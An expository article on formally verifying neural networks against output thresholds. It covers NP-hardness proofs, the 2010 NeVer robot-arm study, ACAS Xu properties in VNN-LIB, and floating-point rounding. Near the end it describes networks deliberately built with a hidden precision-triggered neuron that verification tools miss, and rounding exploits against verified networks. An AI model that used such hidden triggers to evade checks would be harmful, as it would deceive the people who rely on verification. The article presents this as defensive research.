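Integer programming replaces the "or" with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If z ranges from p to q, with p negative and q positive, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ qδ and y ≤ z − p(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting δ = 1 forces y to equal z. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints allow exactly the outputs between ReLU(z) and the upper line of the linear bounds. Integer-programming solvers start from this looser problem and then branch on δ, so they too use a form of branch and bound.

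An integer-programming solver can also find the maximum M of ν(x), which shows how far the network is from exceeding the threshold h. If the solver runs out of time, it reports the largest output it has found and a proven upper limit on M. The threshold holds if the proven limit is at most h, and fails if the largest output found is above h. These guarantees assume exact arithmetic, so a real tool has to allow for rounding errors.

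### Why no fast method is known for all ReLU networks

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes", where "quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

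Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP because a list of the neurons it activates is enough evidence that it does. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether any counterexample activates exactly those neurons.

To show that the problem is as hard as any other in NP, Bollig translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses that must all be true, and each clause offers three alternatives. An example is

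(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The first clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃). This equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. For "not X₁", 1 − x₁ replaces x₁. The values of all k clauses add up to k exactly when the formula is true.

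The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, however, and with every input at 0.5 all the clauses count as true. To rule this out, Bollig adds two neurons per variable that compute

ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5,

which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. In Bollig's version this is a separate output that must equal 0. For threshold safety, it can be a penalty that the network adds to the sum of the clauses, because it is negative everywhere between 0 and 1.

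The network then has one output, and its input box is [0, 1] for every variable. If the formula has a solution, that solution gives the output k. If it has none, the output never exceeds k − 1. In that case, rounding each variable of any input to 0 or 1 makes some clause false, so at the original input that clause contributes at most the total distance by which its three variables moved. The penalties subtract at least as much, and the other clauses contribute at most 1 each. With the upper threshold h = k − 0.5, the network is unsafe exactly when the formula has a solution. In the example, k is 3, and setting X₂ and X₃ to true gives the output 3, above the threshold of 2.5.

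A fast and complete checker for threshold safety could be used to solve every 3SAT instance quickly, and therefore every problem in NP. This holds even for networks with a single layer of ReLU neurons, because the reduction from 3SAT needs only one layer.

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once, but no comparably short evidence is known for a "safe" verdict, and a proof may have to go through an enormous number of cases. The hardness result concerns the worst case, though, and a trained network may be much easier to check than one built from a logic puzzle.

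### One input can be enough

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, proved that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with one input and one output. They pack n true-or-false inputs into a single number between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1. The first layers of the network recover its binary digits, and the remaining layers process those digits as they would the original inputs.

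Some formulas in the printed proof contain slips, but the idea works with the penalised network above. For three digits, the first is

ReLU(x − 3) − ReLU(x − 4),

which is 0 for the whole numbers from 0 to 3 and 1 for those from 4 to 7. The network subtracts four times this digit from x and extracts the next digit from the remainder in the same way. The number 5 gives 1, 0 and 1. Numbers between 3 and 4 give a first digit between 0 and 1, but the penalties already keep the output low for such values.

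The difficulty here comes from depth. With one input and a single layer of m ReLU neurons, the output is a line with at most m bends, so a checker only has to run the network at the bends and at the two ends of the interval. Each extra layer can multiply the number of bends. The digit-extracting layers compute an extremely steep function, so a grid method like Zakrzewski's would need an enormous number of points.

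### Logistic networks and decidability

The problem is decidable for ReLU networks with rational weights, because a program that tries every combination of active and inactive neurons always finishes with the right answer, though it may take a long time. The same argument does not apply to logistic neurons, because their formula contains an exponential and does not split into finitely many linear pieces.

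*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) considers networks that may combine ReLU, the logistic function, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. It shows that verification is decidable for these networks if and only if some program can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. Whether such a program exists is Tarski's exponential function problem, an old question in logic that Bollig described as open in April 2026.

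*Verisig* (2018) proves that verification is decidable for networks with one hidden layer of logistic neurons, under mild assumptions about the weights. For deeper logistic networks, it shows that verification becomes decidable if every constraint may be off by a small chosen amount δ. For an upper threshold h, the checker then reports either that no output exceeds h or that some output comes within δ of exceeding it.

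For threshold safety, the open question matters only when the network's maximum equals h exactly or its minimum equals l exactly. In all other cases, a checker that repeatedly halves the box and bounds the output on each piece eventually finishes, because the bounds approach the true values as the pieces shrink. Pulina and Tacchella instead replaced the logistic function with a coarser approximation that a solver could handle.

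### Wide boxes and tight thresholds

The amount of computation a check needs depends heavily on the width of the box. On the small box with x₁ from 0.6 to 1 and x₂ from −0.4 to 0.4, both sums in the worked network stay positive, so the network's output is 2x₁ and linear bounds immediately give the exact range, [1.2, 2]. On the full square, each neuron is active for some inputs and inactive for others, so both need an approximation or a split. In a large network, a wide box can leave thousands of neurons in this state.

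Success on images is therefore only limited evidence about threshold safety. The usual robustness check lets each pixel change by a few per cent at most, so many neurons keep the same state throughout the box. A threshold on a physical quantity usually has to hold over a whole operating range, so the box is far wider in each input, even though there may be only five inputs instead of thousands.

Thresholds close to the true range also take a lot of computation to prove. With interval propagation on the worked network, a piece of the square that touches the edge x₁ = 1 and has width w in x₂ gets the upper bound 2 + w. Proving a threshold h requires w to be at most h − 2 for every such piece, so covering the edge takes at least 2/(h − 2) pieces. That is 2 pieces for h = 3, 20 for h = 2.1 and 200 for h = 2.01. For h = 2, splitting the square never ends, although the network is safe and splitting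 the ReLU neurons proves it in five steps.

Thresholds just inside the true range are also hard to check, because the region of inputs that violates them is tiny. With h = 1.9999, for example, random search will probably miss it. A rough bound is enough to prove the condition when h is far above the maximum, and almost any search finds a counterexample when h is far below it. A bisection search for the true output range gets harder as it proceeds, because each trial threshold is closer to the maximum than most of the earlier ones.

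### What tools could do in 2026

Developers compare their tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of test problems. The teams had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers published the final problems, so they could not tune the settings to those problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* covers the latest round, in Lisbon, in which the organisers again ran every tool themselves on standard cloud hardware.

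α,β-CROWN won the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025. It first tries linear bounds with adjustable slopes. If they fail, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into subproblems. Much of its speed comes from running on GPUs, where it can bound thousands of subproblems at the same time. It now includes the method from *Clip-and-Verify*.

Most published results concern the robustness of image classifiers, and a complete tool can run out of time on even small ones. In the study by Marzari and colleagues, the strict check timed out on 12 of 50 small photographs. Shmuel and Katz tested their joint bounds on networks that recognise handwritten digits. With these bounds, Marabou, a widely used verification tool, solved 49% more queries in 17% less time. On 500 problems with digits and small photographs, Ren and colleagues reduced the average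 time by 17 to 30%, and the largest reduction was 44.7%. The trees in their study had 163 subproblems for the easiest network and 2,535 for the hardest. These gains are useful but do not change how fast the number of cases grows with the size of the network.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used a test network with 4,096 inputs and a single layer of 262,144 ReLU neurons, whose weights take up about 4 gigabytes. Computing linear bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs took almost 27 gigabytes on one GPU, or about half that on each GPU when split between two. The method they used to split the work is the one that badly loosened the bounds of deeper networks. A second method stores only part of the weights on each GPU and assembles each layer when needed. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39%. With it, they completed a "safe" proof for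 a large network that sorts photographs into 100 categories, taken from the 2024 competition. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights, and neither method divides the slopes between GPUs.

For networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft-avoidance networks ACAS Xu, splitting the box often works better than splitting neurons. Halving the range of one of five inputs tightens the bounds throughout the network, but doing the same to one pixel among thousands changes almost nothing. Vorobyov and Ilyushin single out the tool VeriNet as particularly effective at splitting the box. Threshold safety over an operating range usually involves few inputs, so a tool's ranking on image problems may be a poor guide to its performance on such a check.

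## The 2010 robot-arm study that set out the definition

Pulina and Tacchella published their definition together with NeVer, a tool that checks whether a network meets it. Their test case was the Unimate PUMA 500, an industrial robot arm with six rotating joints. They trained a network that was tiny by today's standards, found that it violated the thresholds they wanted, and tried to repair it.

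### Predicting the position of the hand

The arm's six joint angles determine the position of its hand, a relation engineers call forward kinematics. The network had to learn one coordinate of that position, in metres from the centre of the robot's workspace.

Pulina and Tacchella produced the 141 training examples with ROBOOP, a software library that simulates the arm. They based the desired thresholds of ±0.35 metres on the labels of these examples. The network had six inputs, three logistic neurons and one output, with 25 weights and biases in total. Training took 0.64 seconds. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the root mean squared error was 0.024 metres, which they describe as very satisfactory for this kind of network.

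This task doesn't require a neural network. The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* points out that adding vectors gives the hand's exact position from the joint angles. This is an advantage in a test case, because the simulator can give the correct answer for any input on which the network seems to go wrong.

### Replacing the logistic curve with steps

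The logistic function σ contains an exponential, which a solver for linear constraints cannot handle. Pulina and Tacchella therefore replaced the curve with a staircase of intervals. They cut the horizontal axis into steps of width p and used a single interval for all the values of σ on a step. The curve is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 across any step. If a step starts at s, then

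σ(s) ≤ σ(r) ≤ σ(s) + p/4 for every r from s to s + p.

With p = 0.5, the step from 0 to 0.5 gets the interval [0.5, 0.625], which fits closely because σ rises from 0.5 to 0.622 there. The fit is looser where the curve is flatter. For example, the step from 1 to 1.5 gets [0.731, 0.856], but σ only reaches 0.818. The staircase has a finite number of steps because the single interval [0, p/4] covers the far left of the curve, where σ is below p/4, and [1 − p/4, 1] covers the far right.

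The simplified model handles the weighted sums by interval propagation, so it produces an output interval instead of a single output.

If the simplified model is safe, so is the real network. For any input x in the box, each weighted sum yⱼ falls on some step of the staircase, and the interval for that step contains σ(yⱼ). Multiplying this interval by the output weight cⱼ gives an interval that contains cⱼσ(yⱼ), and adding these intervals and the bias gives one that contains ν(x). If all the model's output intervals stay within the thresholds, so does ν(x). This holds for every p, however coarse. The argument is a case of abstract interpretation, a method that Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs.

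The reverse does not hold, because the model can overestimate the network's output.

### The refinement loop

NeVer passes the model, the input box and the thresholds to the solver HySAT. If HySAT proves that the model has no violation, NeVer reports that the network is safe. Otherwise HySAT returns a small box of inputs for which the model's output interval extends beyond the thresholds. NeVer then runs the real network at the midpoint of this box. If the output is outside the thresholds, the midpoint is a counterexample and the network is unsafe. If not, NeVer treats the violation as spurious, divides p by 1.1 and starts again.

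The midpoint test can miss a real counterexample elsewhere in the small box. A miss adds passes through the loop but cannot produce a false "safe" verdict, because that verdict always requires a proof from HySAT.

A network with a single neuron, ν(x) = σ(x), shows how the loop works. Suppose the input box is [−2, 2] and the upper threshold is 0.9. The largest output is σ(2) ≈ 0.881, so the network is safe. With p = 0.5, the model gives the interval [0.875, 1] at x = 2, which extends above 0.9. Running the network at x = 2 gives 0.881, so the violation is spurious. With p = 0.05, the interval at x = 2 is [0.881, 0.893] and the intervals for all other inputs are lower, which proves the network is safe.

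Contrary to Pulina and Tacchella's statement, a smaller p does not always give an interval inside the earlier one, because the ends of the steps move when p changes. When p goes from 0.5 to 0.4545, the interval at 0.47 changes from [0.5, 0.625] to [0.612, 0.725], so its upper end rises. The overestimate still shrinks towards zero as p does, because the interval for a single value is never wider than p/4.

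The loop resembles counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established method for checking hardware and software. That method uses a spurious counterexample to find where the model needs more detail. In NeVer, a spurious counterexample only triggers the refinement, which gives every neuron the same smaller p.

### The cost of smaller steps

Starting with a very small p would avoid most spurious counterexamples but make the problem much harder to solve. Pulina and Tacchella measured this with thresholds of ±0.65 metres, because NeVer can prove that the output stays within them on the first pass with p = 0.5. The step counts in the table follow from the formulas above, and the other figures are Pulina and Tacchella's. The numbers of variables and clauses measure the size of the logical problem inside HySAT.

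| Step width p | Steps per neuron (approx.) | Variables | Clauses | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 175 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 seconds |
| 0.005 | 2,700 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 27 hours |

The extra precision didn't change the answer, which was "safe" all three times. The first tenfold reduction in p multiplied the solver's time by more than 200, and the second by more than 3,000. One likely reason is that the solver has to consider combinations of steps across the three neurons. There are about 500 combinations for p = 0.5 and 20 billion for p = 0.005, although a good solver rules out most of them in groups. Starting with wide steps and narrowing them only when necessary avoids much of this work.

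### The thresholds that failed and the ones that held

Pulina and Tacchella began with the thresholds they wanted, ±0.35 metres, and widened them until NeVer found a proof that the network's output stayed within them. They then narrowed the thresholds to find the tightest pair that still held. The reported times include training.

| Thresholds (m) | Result | Passes | Last p | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
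| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 0.26 | 1.95 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 0.23 | 3.15 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 0.18 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 0.19 | 6.16 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The two pairs of thresholds closest to the network's true output range needed the most passes. The tightest thresholds that NeVer could prove, ±0.575 metres, are 64% wider than the ones Pulina and Tacchella wanted, and they concede that thresholds this wide would not be very satisfactory in practice.

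The network can have an error of 2.4 centimetres and still make predictions beyond 55 centimetres, because the error was measured on the 141 examples, whereas threshold safety covers every combination of joint angles in the box. Even a grid with only three angles per joint has 3⁶ = 729 combinations, so 141 examples leave large parts of the box empty. The largest error in cross-validation was 12.3 centimetres, and the hand was never more than 35 centimetres from the centre, so no prediction in that test was beyond 47.3 centimetres. The predictions beyond 55 centimetres therefore almost certainly come from joint angles unlike those in the examples.

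Pulina and Tacchella describe one set of angles for which the simulator placed the hand at 0.17 metres but the network predicted 0.484. The error of 31 centimetres is 13 times the root mean squared error. The simulated position was well within the wanted range, so the out-of-range prediction resulted from the network's error rather than from thresholds that were too strict for this input. Ten inputs chosen at random did not, on average, produce a prediction outside the range.

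### Retraining on spurious counterexamples

The set of angles with the 31-centimetre error came from a spurious counterexample. NeVer had found it while checking thresholds of ±0.575 metres, and it was spurious because 0.484 is within them. Pulina and Tacchella suspected that such inputs are weak spots of the real network as well as of the model. To test this, they added the input and its correct position from the simulator to the training data, then trained a new network on the resulting 142 examples.

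NeVer proved the new network safe with thresholds of ±0.40 metres. For comparison, the researchers trained ten other networks, each on the original data plus one random input and its correct position. The tightest thresholds for these networks ranged from ±0.47 to ±0.60 metres.

They then repeated the experiment, starting from the 142 examples. Adding a second spurious counterexample brought the thresholds down to ±0.355 metres, 5 millimetres wider than they wanted. The ten networks trained with a random addition instead reached thresholds between ±0.40 and ±0.56 metres.

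In both rounds, the network trained on the spurious counterexample did better than all ten others. If the choice of input made no difference, this would happen with probability 1/11 in each round, or 1/121 in both. The result is fairly strong evidence that the choice mattered for this arm and this small network, but little evidence about other tasks.

The experiment relied on a simulator to supply the correct outputs. Developers usually lack one, so Pulina and Tacchella built a version that works without it. Whenever NeVer finds a spurious counterexample, it adds the input to the training data with the network's own output as the label, trains a new network and reduces p. This automatic version failed for ±0.35, ±0.40 and ±0.425 metres and succeeded for ±0.45 after three passes and 3.1 seconds. The proven thresholds were about 29% wider than Pulina and Tacchella wanted, instead of 64%.

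Reducing p mattered here too. With p fixed at 0.5, the automatic version still reached ±0.45, but took 36 passes and 59 seconds. By then the added examples equaled about a quarter of the original data, which, according to the study, carries a high risk of overfitting.

The automatic labels can be badly wrong. For the spurious counterexample described above, this version would have recorded the correct position as 0.484 metres, although the hand was at 0.17 metres. These labels always lie within the thresholds under test, so training on them may well keep the network's output within those thresholds, but it can also reinforce an error. The study reports the thresholds that the repaired networks met but not how accurate their predictions were.

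Retraining does not always make a network safer. One network retrained with a random extra example was safe only for ±0.60 metres, worse than the original network's ±0.575, even though the example was correct. Pulina and Tacchella acknowledged that adding an example can make a network fail thresholds it previously met, so every retrained network must be checked again. They also had no theory of why spurious counterexamples work better than random inputs.

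In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) provide some theory for a related method that uses real counterexamples. They cite the 2010 study as an early example of repair that alternates between finding violations and removing them. In the version they analyse, a verifier finds a counterexample, and the network must then be trained to satisfy the requirement at every counterexample found so far. This repeats until the verifier finds no more.

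They asked whether the process always ends. They proved that it does for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons, and that it can go on forever for ReLU networks if the set of inputs is unbounded. They could not settle the question for ReLU networks on an input box, which is the case that matters for threshold safety. Their proofs that the process ends rely on the verifier returning the worst counterexample each time. In their experiments, however, stopping at the first counterexample was consistently faster, because finding the worst one took more time than it saved by reducing the number of rounds.

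Retraining in a loop is also a practical problem for large networks. It was easy when training took less than a second, but training a large network can take days or weeks, according to the blog post. NeVer's check works without the repair, so it would still be useful for a network that is too slow to retrain.

### Solver comparisons and later tools

Several solvers besides HySAT could search for violations. In 2011, Pulina and Tacchella compared the leading general-purpose solvers on problems of this kind. The problems were hard for all of them, which limited the networks they could verify. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) made a more extensive comparison using a new robot-arm task, in which the network predicts forces and torques from the positions and speeds of the joints. That function is much harder to work out by hand than the one for the arm's position.

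According to Leofante and colleagues, the 2012 study also went beyond fixed thresholds by adding local conditions, which apply near particular inputs, and a condition on how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. But its networks still had only tens of neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported in *Reluplex* that the approach was limited to networks with 20 hidden neurons. Their solver handled ReLU directly, without a staircase approximation, and checked aircraft-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each.

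Logistic networks have remained difficult for general-purpose solvers. In tests published in 2023, only one solver could verify any of them within an hour, and it did so consistently only for networks with 16 or 24 neurons.

The group's later tools replace the single step width with separate settings for each neuron. In *pyNeVer*, Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella describe a program that can treat each ReLU neuron either exactly, by splitting it, or roughly, with linear bounds. They ran it on nine checks of the ACAS Xu aircraft-avoidance networks, each testing whether the network ever outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. The rough method took 2 or 3 seconds per check but proved none. The exact method proved all nine, in 33 to 460 seconds. Treating just one neuron per layer exactly proved seven of the nine, in 9 to 31 seconds.

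The 2010 study did not use spurious counterexamples to decide where to make the model more precise. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, tried using them to choose which neurons to treat exactly. They ran two versions ten times on each of nine checks, and the versions succeeded in 58 and 55 of their 90 runs. The existing method, which chooses neurons by how loose their bounds are, proved all nine checks with the same number of exact neurons. Demarchi and Guidotti think the existing method did better because it recalculates the bounds after each layer, taking into account the neurons it has already made exact.

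*NeVer2* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2024) added a graphical interface for people with little experience of verification. Users can draw a network, train it and define an input box by entering a lower and an upper limit for each input. The tool can verify networks with ReLU, logistic or tanh neurons. It was slower than α,β-CROWN in most of the paper's tests but faster than NNV, a tool built on similar algorithms.

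## From physical units to the program that runs

Pulina and Tacchella could state their thresholds in metres because their network output a length in metres. Many networks use rescaled numbers instead, and every computer rounds its results. Engineers therefore have to translate a physical requirement several times before a proof applies to the program that runs, and each translation can go wrong. Property 1 of the ACAS Xu aircraft-avoidance networks is a well-documented example.

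### Property 1 in feet and seconds

The 45 ACAS Xu networks come from a prototype for unmanned aircraft. Each network scores five instructions: "clear of conflict", which means keeping the present course, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. *Reluplex* defines ten properties for these networks. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet (17 kilometres) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more.

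These conditions set only three of the input box's ten bounds. The others come from the networks' operating range, which *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) takes from the scaling of the training data. The distance goes up to 60,760 feet and the aircraft's own speed up to 1,200 feet per second. The intruder's speed starts at 0, and both angles cover the full circle. The resulting box takes up about 0.02% of the operating range by volume.

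Before the networks receive the inputs, a program converts them from physical units such as feet and radians by subtracting a constant from each and dividing the result by another constant. The scores also have their own scale. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for CAISAR, a platform that runs several verification tools on one specification, gives the scaled limits, rounded here to five decimals.

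| Quantity | Physical limits | Subtract | Divide by | Scaled limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (ft) | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | 0.6 to 0.67986 |
| Direction of the intruder (rad) | −π to π | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Heading of the intruder (rad) | −π to π | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Own speed (ft/s) | 1,145 to 1,200 | 650 | 1,100 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed (ft/s) | 0 to 60 | 600 | 1,200 | −0.5 to −0.45 |
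| "Clear of conflict" score | at most 1,500 | 7.51888 | 373.94992 | at most 3.99113 |

The distance of 55,947.691 feet becomes exactly 0.6 after scaling, and the two speed limits become 0.45 and −0.45. Whoever wrote the property probably chose the box in the network's units and converted it to physical units afterwards, so the distance may have no special meaning in aviation. The threshold of 1,500, by contrast, is a round number before scaling but not after.

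If a user enters the distance in feet for a network that expects a scaled value of about 0.6, the tool checks inputs that never occur and gives a meaningless verdict without warning. According to MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, the literature contains two versions of the ACAS Xu networks. In one example, MathWorks has to rescale both the weights and the inputs before applying settings intended for the competition's version. Building the scaling into the first layer avoids the problem and lets the box stay in feet, because a weight w on (x − c)/r has the same effect as a weight w/r on x plus a constant.

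*Reluplex* proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The proofs took 394,517 seconds in total, an average of about 2 hours and 40 minutes each. In the tutorial, the tool nnenum proved the property for the first network within a ten-minute limit, while Marabou ran out of time.

### What a score of 1,500 decides

ACAS Xu issues the instruction with the lowest score, so a limit on one score does not determine which instruction it issues. If "clear of conflict" scores 1,400 and a strong left turn scores 1,200, the network satisfies property 1 but advises the turn. The network can also violate property 1 and still advise the aircraft to keep its course, as when "clear of conflict" scores 1,600 and every turn scores higher.

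Real networks can keep the score within the limit and still rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option. Property 2 uses the same box and requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest, and therefore worst, score. *Reluplex* tested 36 networks and found counterexamples for 35. Since only four networks lack a proof of property 1, at least 31 keep the score within 1,500 throughout the box but violate property 2 somewhere in it. The researchers accepted this because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous instruction, which was a turn for all 36.

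Even a proof that compares all five scores covers only one decision, not a whole flight. Property 1 is more useful as a test case for tools than as a safety requirement for aircraft.

### Writing the violation in VNN-LIB

Verification tools usually read the network from a file in the ONNX format and the property from a second file in a format called VNN-LIB. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, a paper with Pulina and Tacchella among its authors, describe the format. Apart from the lines that declare the variables, property 1 looks like this:

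```
(assert (and (<= 0.6 X_0) (<= X_0 0.6798577687)))
(assert (and (<= -0.5 X_1) (<= X_1 0.5)))
(assert (and (<= -0.5 X_2) (<= X_2 0.5)))
(assert (and (<= 0.45 X_3) (<= X_3 0.5)))
(assert (and (<= -0.5 X_4) (<= X_4 -0.45)))
(assert (>= Y_0 3.9911256459))
```

The operator comes first in each comparison, so the first line means 0.6 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.6798577687. The first five lines describe the box, and the last describes the violation, a score of 1,500 or more. Property 1 holds if no input satisfies all six lines.

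In CAISAR's own language, the user writes the requirement, a score of at most 3.99113, and the platform converts it for each tool. It is easy to copy that requirement into a VNN-LIB file by mistake. The tool would then search for an input with an acceptable score, quickly find one, and report "satisfiable", as if the network were unsafe.

Demarchi and colleagues give an example with two thresholds. A network imitates a car's adaptive cruise control and must suggest an acceleration between −3 and 1. The violation is then

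```
(assert (or (<= Y_0 -3.0) (>= Y_0 1.0)))
```

An acceleration of exactly 1 is safe under the 2010 definition, but it satisfies this line because ≥ includes equality. If the network's last layers clip the acceleration to the range from −3 to 1, any unclipped value above 1 becomes exactly 1, and the tool reports a violation even though the output is safe under the definition.

Strict inequalities (> and < instead of ≥ and ≤) would match the definition, but some solvers cannot handle them. The *Reluplex* algorithm, for instance, omits them for simplicity. The user can instead move the threshold in the file slightly outwards, for example from 1 to 1.000001. Using ≥ and ≤ with the original threshold never produces a false proof, since a network whose output never reaches 1 also never exceeds it.

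A more serious gap in VNN-LIB 1.0 was that users could not state what kind of numbers a network uses. Tools often treat the variables as real numbers, while the running network uses rounded ones. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) also criticise version 1.0 for lacking a formal grammar, which led developers to implement incompatible variants. In version 2.0, the user declares a number type, such as 64-bit floating point, for every input and output, and each query has a precise mathematical meaning. That meaning still depends on the ONNX file, and ONNX lacks a formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

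### Rounding and the order of additions

A 32-bit floating-point number, the usual kind in neural networks, holds 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The computer rounds the result of each operation to a number it can store, so the order of additions can change the final result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 binary digits and rounds to 2²⁴. Reordered as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, the same sum gives 1.

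Rounding can defeat a correct proof when the true output range touches a threshold. Consider the network

ν(x) = −1 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

on the interval [0, 1] with thresholds [−1, 0]. In exact arithmetic the output is 0 for every x in the interval, so the network is safe. For x = 0.00000009, a 32-bit program rounds x + 1 to about 1.00000012. Adding this to −1 gives 0.00000012, and subtracting x leaves about 0.00000003, which is above the threshold. A program that adds the −1 last gets exactly 0.

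Rounding can also make a calculated bound invalid. Interval propagation usually evaluates an activation function only at the two ends of an interval, which works if the function never decreases. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic. However, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that in 32-bit arithmetic an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. A checker that evaluates only the ends of an interval could therefore miss the largest output.

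The box has a similar problem, because 0.45 cannot be written exactly in binary. In CAISAR's specification, the lower limit for the aircraft's own speed is the nearest 64-bit number, which is slightly above 0.45. The nearest 32-bit number is about 0.44999999. A 32-bit program that converts a speed of exactly 1,145 feet per second would therefore give the network an input just outside the verified box. The proof would cover this input if the ends of the box were first rounded outwards.

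### Verified networks that failed when they ran

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for cases in which a network barely passes verification. They used MIPVerify, a tool designed to be complete, to check whether small changes to an image could alter its classification. They adjusted each image's brightness until it only just passed this check, then used the tool to find the altered version closest to being misclassified. Finally, they changed that version's pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 until the running program misclassified it.

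They tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing the same network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. One method, Winograd convolution, accounted for 32 of the 82. It is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors.

The looser bounds of CROWN, an incomplete method, gave some protection. CROWN could not prove any of the brightness-adjusted digits safe, because its bounds require a larger margin between the output and the threshold. Jia and Rinard then built a network to exploit CROWN, and found misclassified inputs for all five methods. They point out that multiplying such a network's scores by ten million would make the rounding errors as large as ordinary scores.

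A deployed network can also behave completely differently from the one in the proof. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) demonstrated this in *No Soundness in the Real World* by hiding a neuron in a network for handwritten digits. The neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and the network uses this difference to switch to wrong answers. It classified 98.11% of the test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another version's answers depended on the order of additions. On the same graphics processor, it classified 0.11% of the images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

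Szász and colleagues ran eight verification tools on the altered networks. All eight missed the fault that depends on precision and the hardest of three faults that depend on the order of additions, although no computing environment in the study triggered the second one. The tools analyse the network in exact arithmetic, where these faults do not appear.

These attacks were deliberate, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a weight of 16.8 million that another weight cancels exactly. An honest developer therefore mainly has to worry about the small errors that Jia and Rinard exploited. The attacks matter more to a buyer who accepts a stranger's network because a tool has verified it.

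### A margin inside the thresholds

One remedy is to prove that the output stays within slightly narrower thresholds than the application needs. If the running program's output never differs from the exact output by more than δ, a proof for [l + δ, h − δ] guarantees that the program stays within [l, h]. For property 1, proving a limit of 1,499 instead of 1,500 would leave a margin of 0.0027 on the network's scale. That is more than 11,000 times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 4, which is 0.00000024.

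Jia and Rinard warn that a margin chosen by feel guarantees nothing, so the developer has to prove that δ is large enough. For a neuron with n inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, a standard limit on the rounding error of its weighted sum is about

(n + 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ| + |b|).

This limit holds for every order of additions. With 50 inputs and terms whose sizes add up to 10, it is about 0.00003. For the hidden neuron 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, it is about 6, much larger than the difference between 0 and 1. A checker that used this limit would therefore not have relied on the neuron's output. Winograd convolution needs a separate analysis because it does more than reorder the additions.

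The errors of each layer pass through the weights of the next, so the provable δ grows with depth and may be far larger than any error that occurs. The margin also excludes some safe networks, because a network whose true output range touches a threshold can never pass. The developer then has to retrain the network or persuade the user to accept wider thresholds. Narrower thresholds also usually take longer to prove.

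### Proofs about the program itself

The other remedy is to include the rounding in the proof. Szász and colleagues point out that bounds are reliable if the program always adds in the same order and the checker uses exactly the same order, precision and rounding. Fixing the order rules out some of the parallel processing that makes networks fast. The developer has to repeat the proof after any change to the processor, software library or batch size that alters the order or the rounding.

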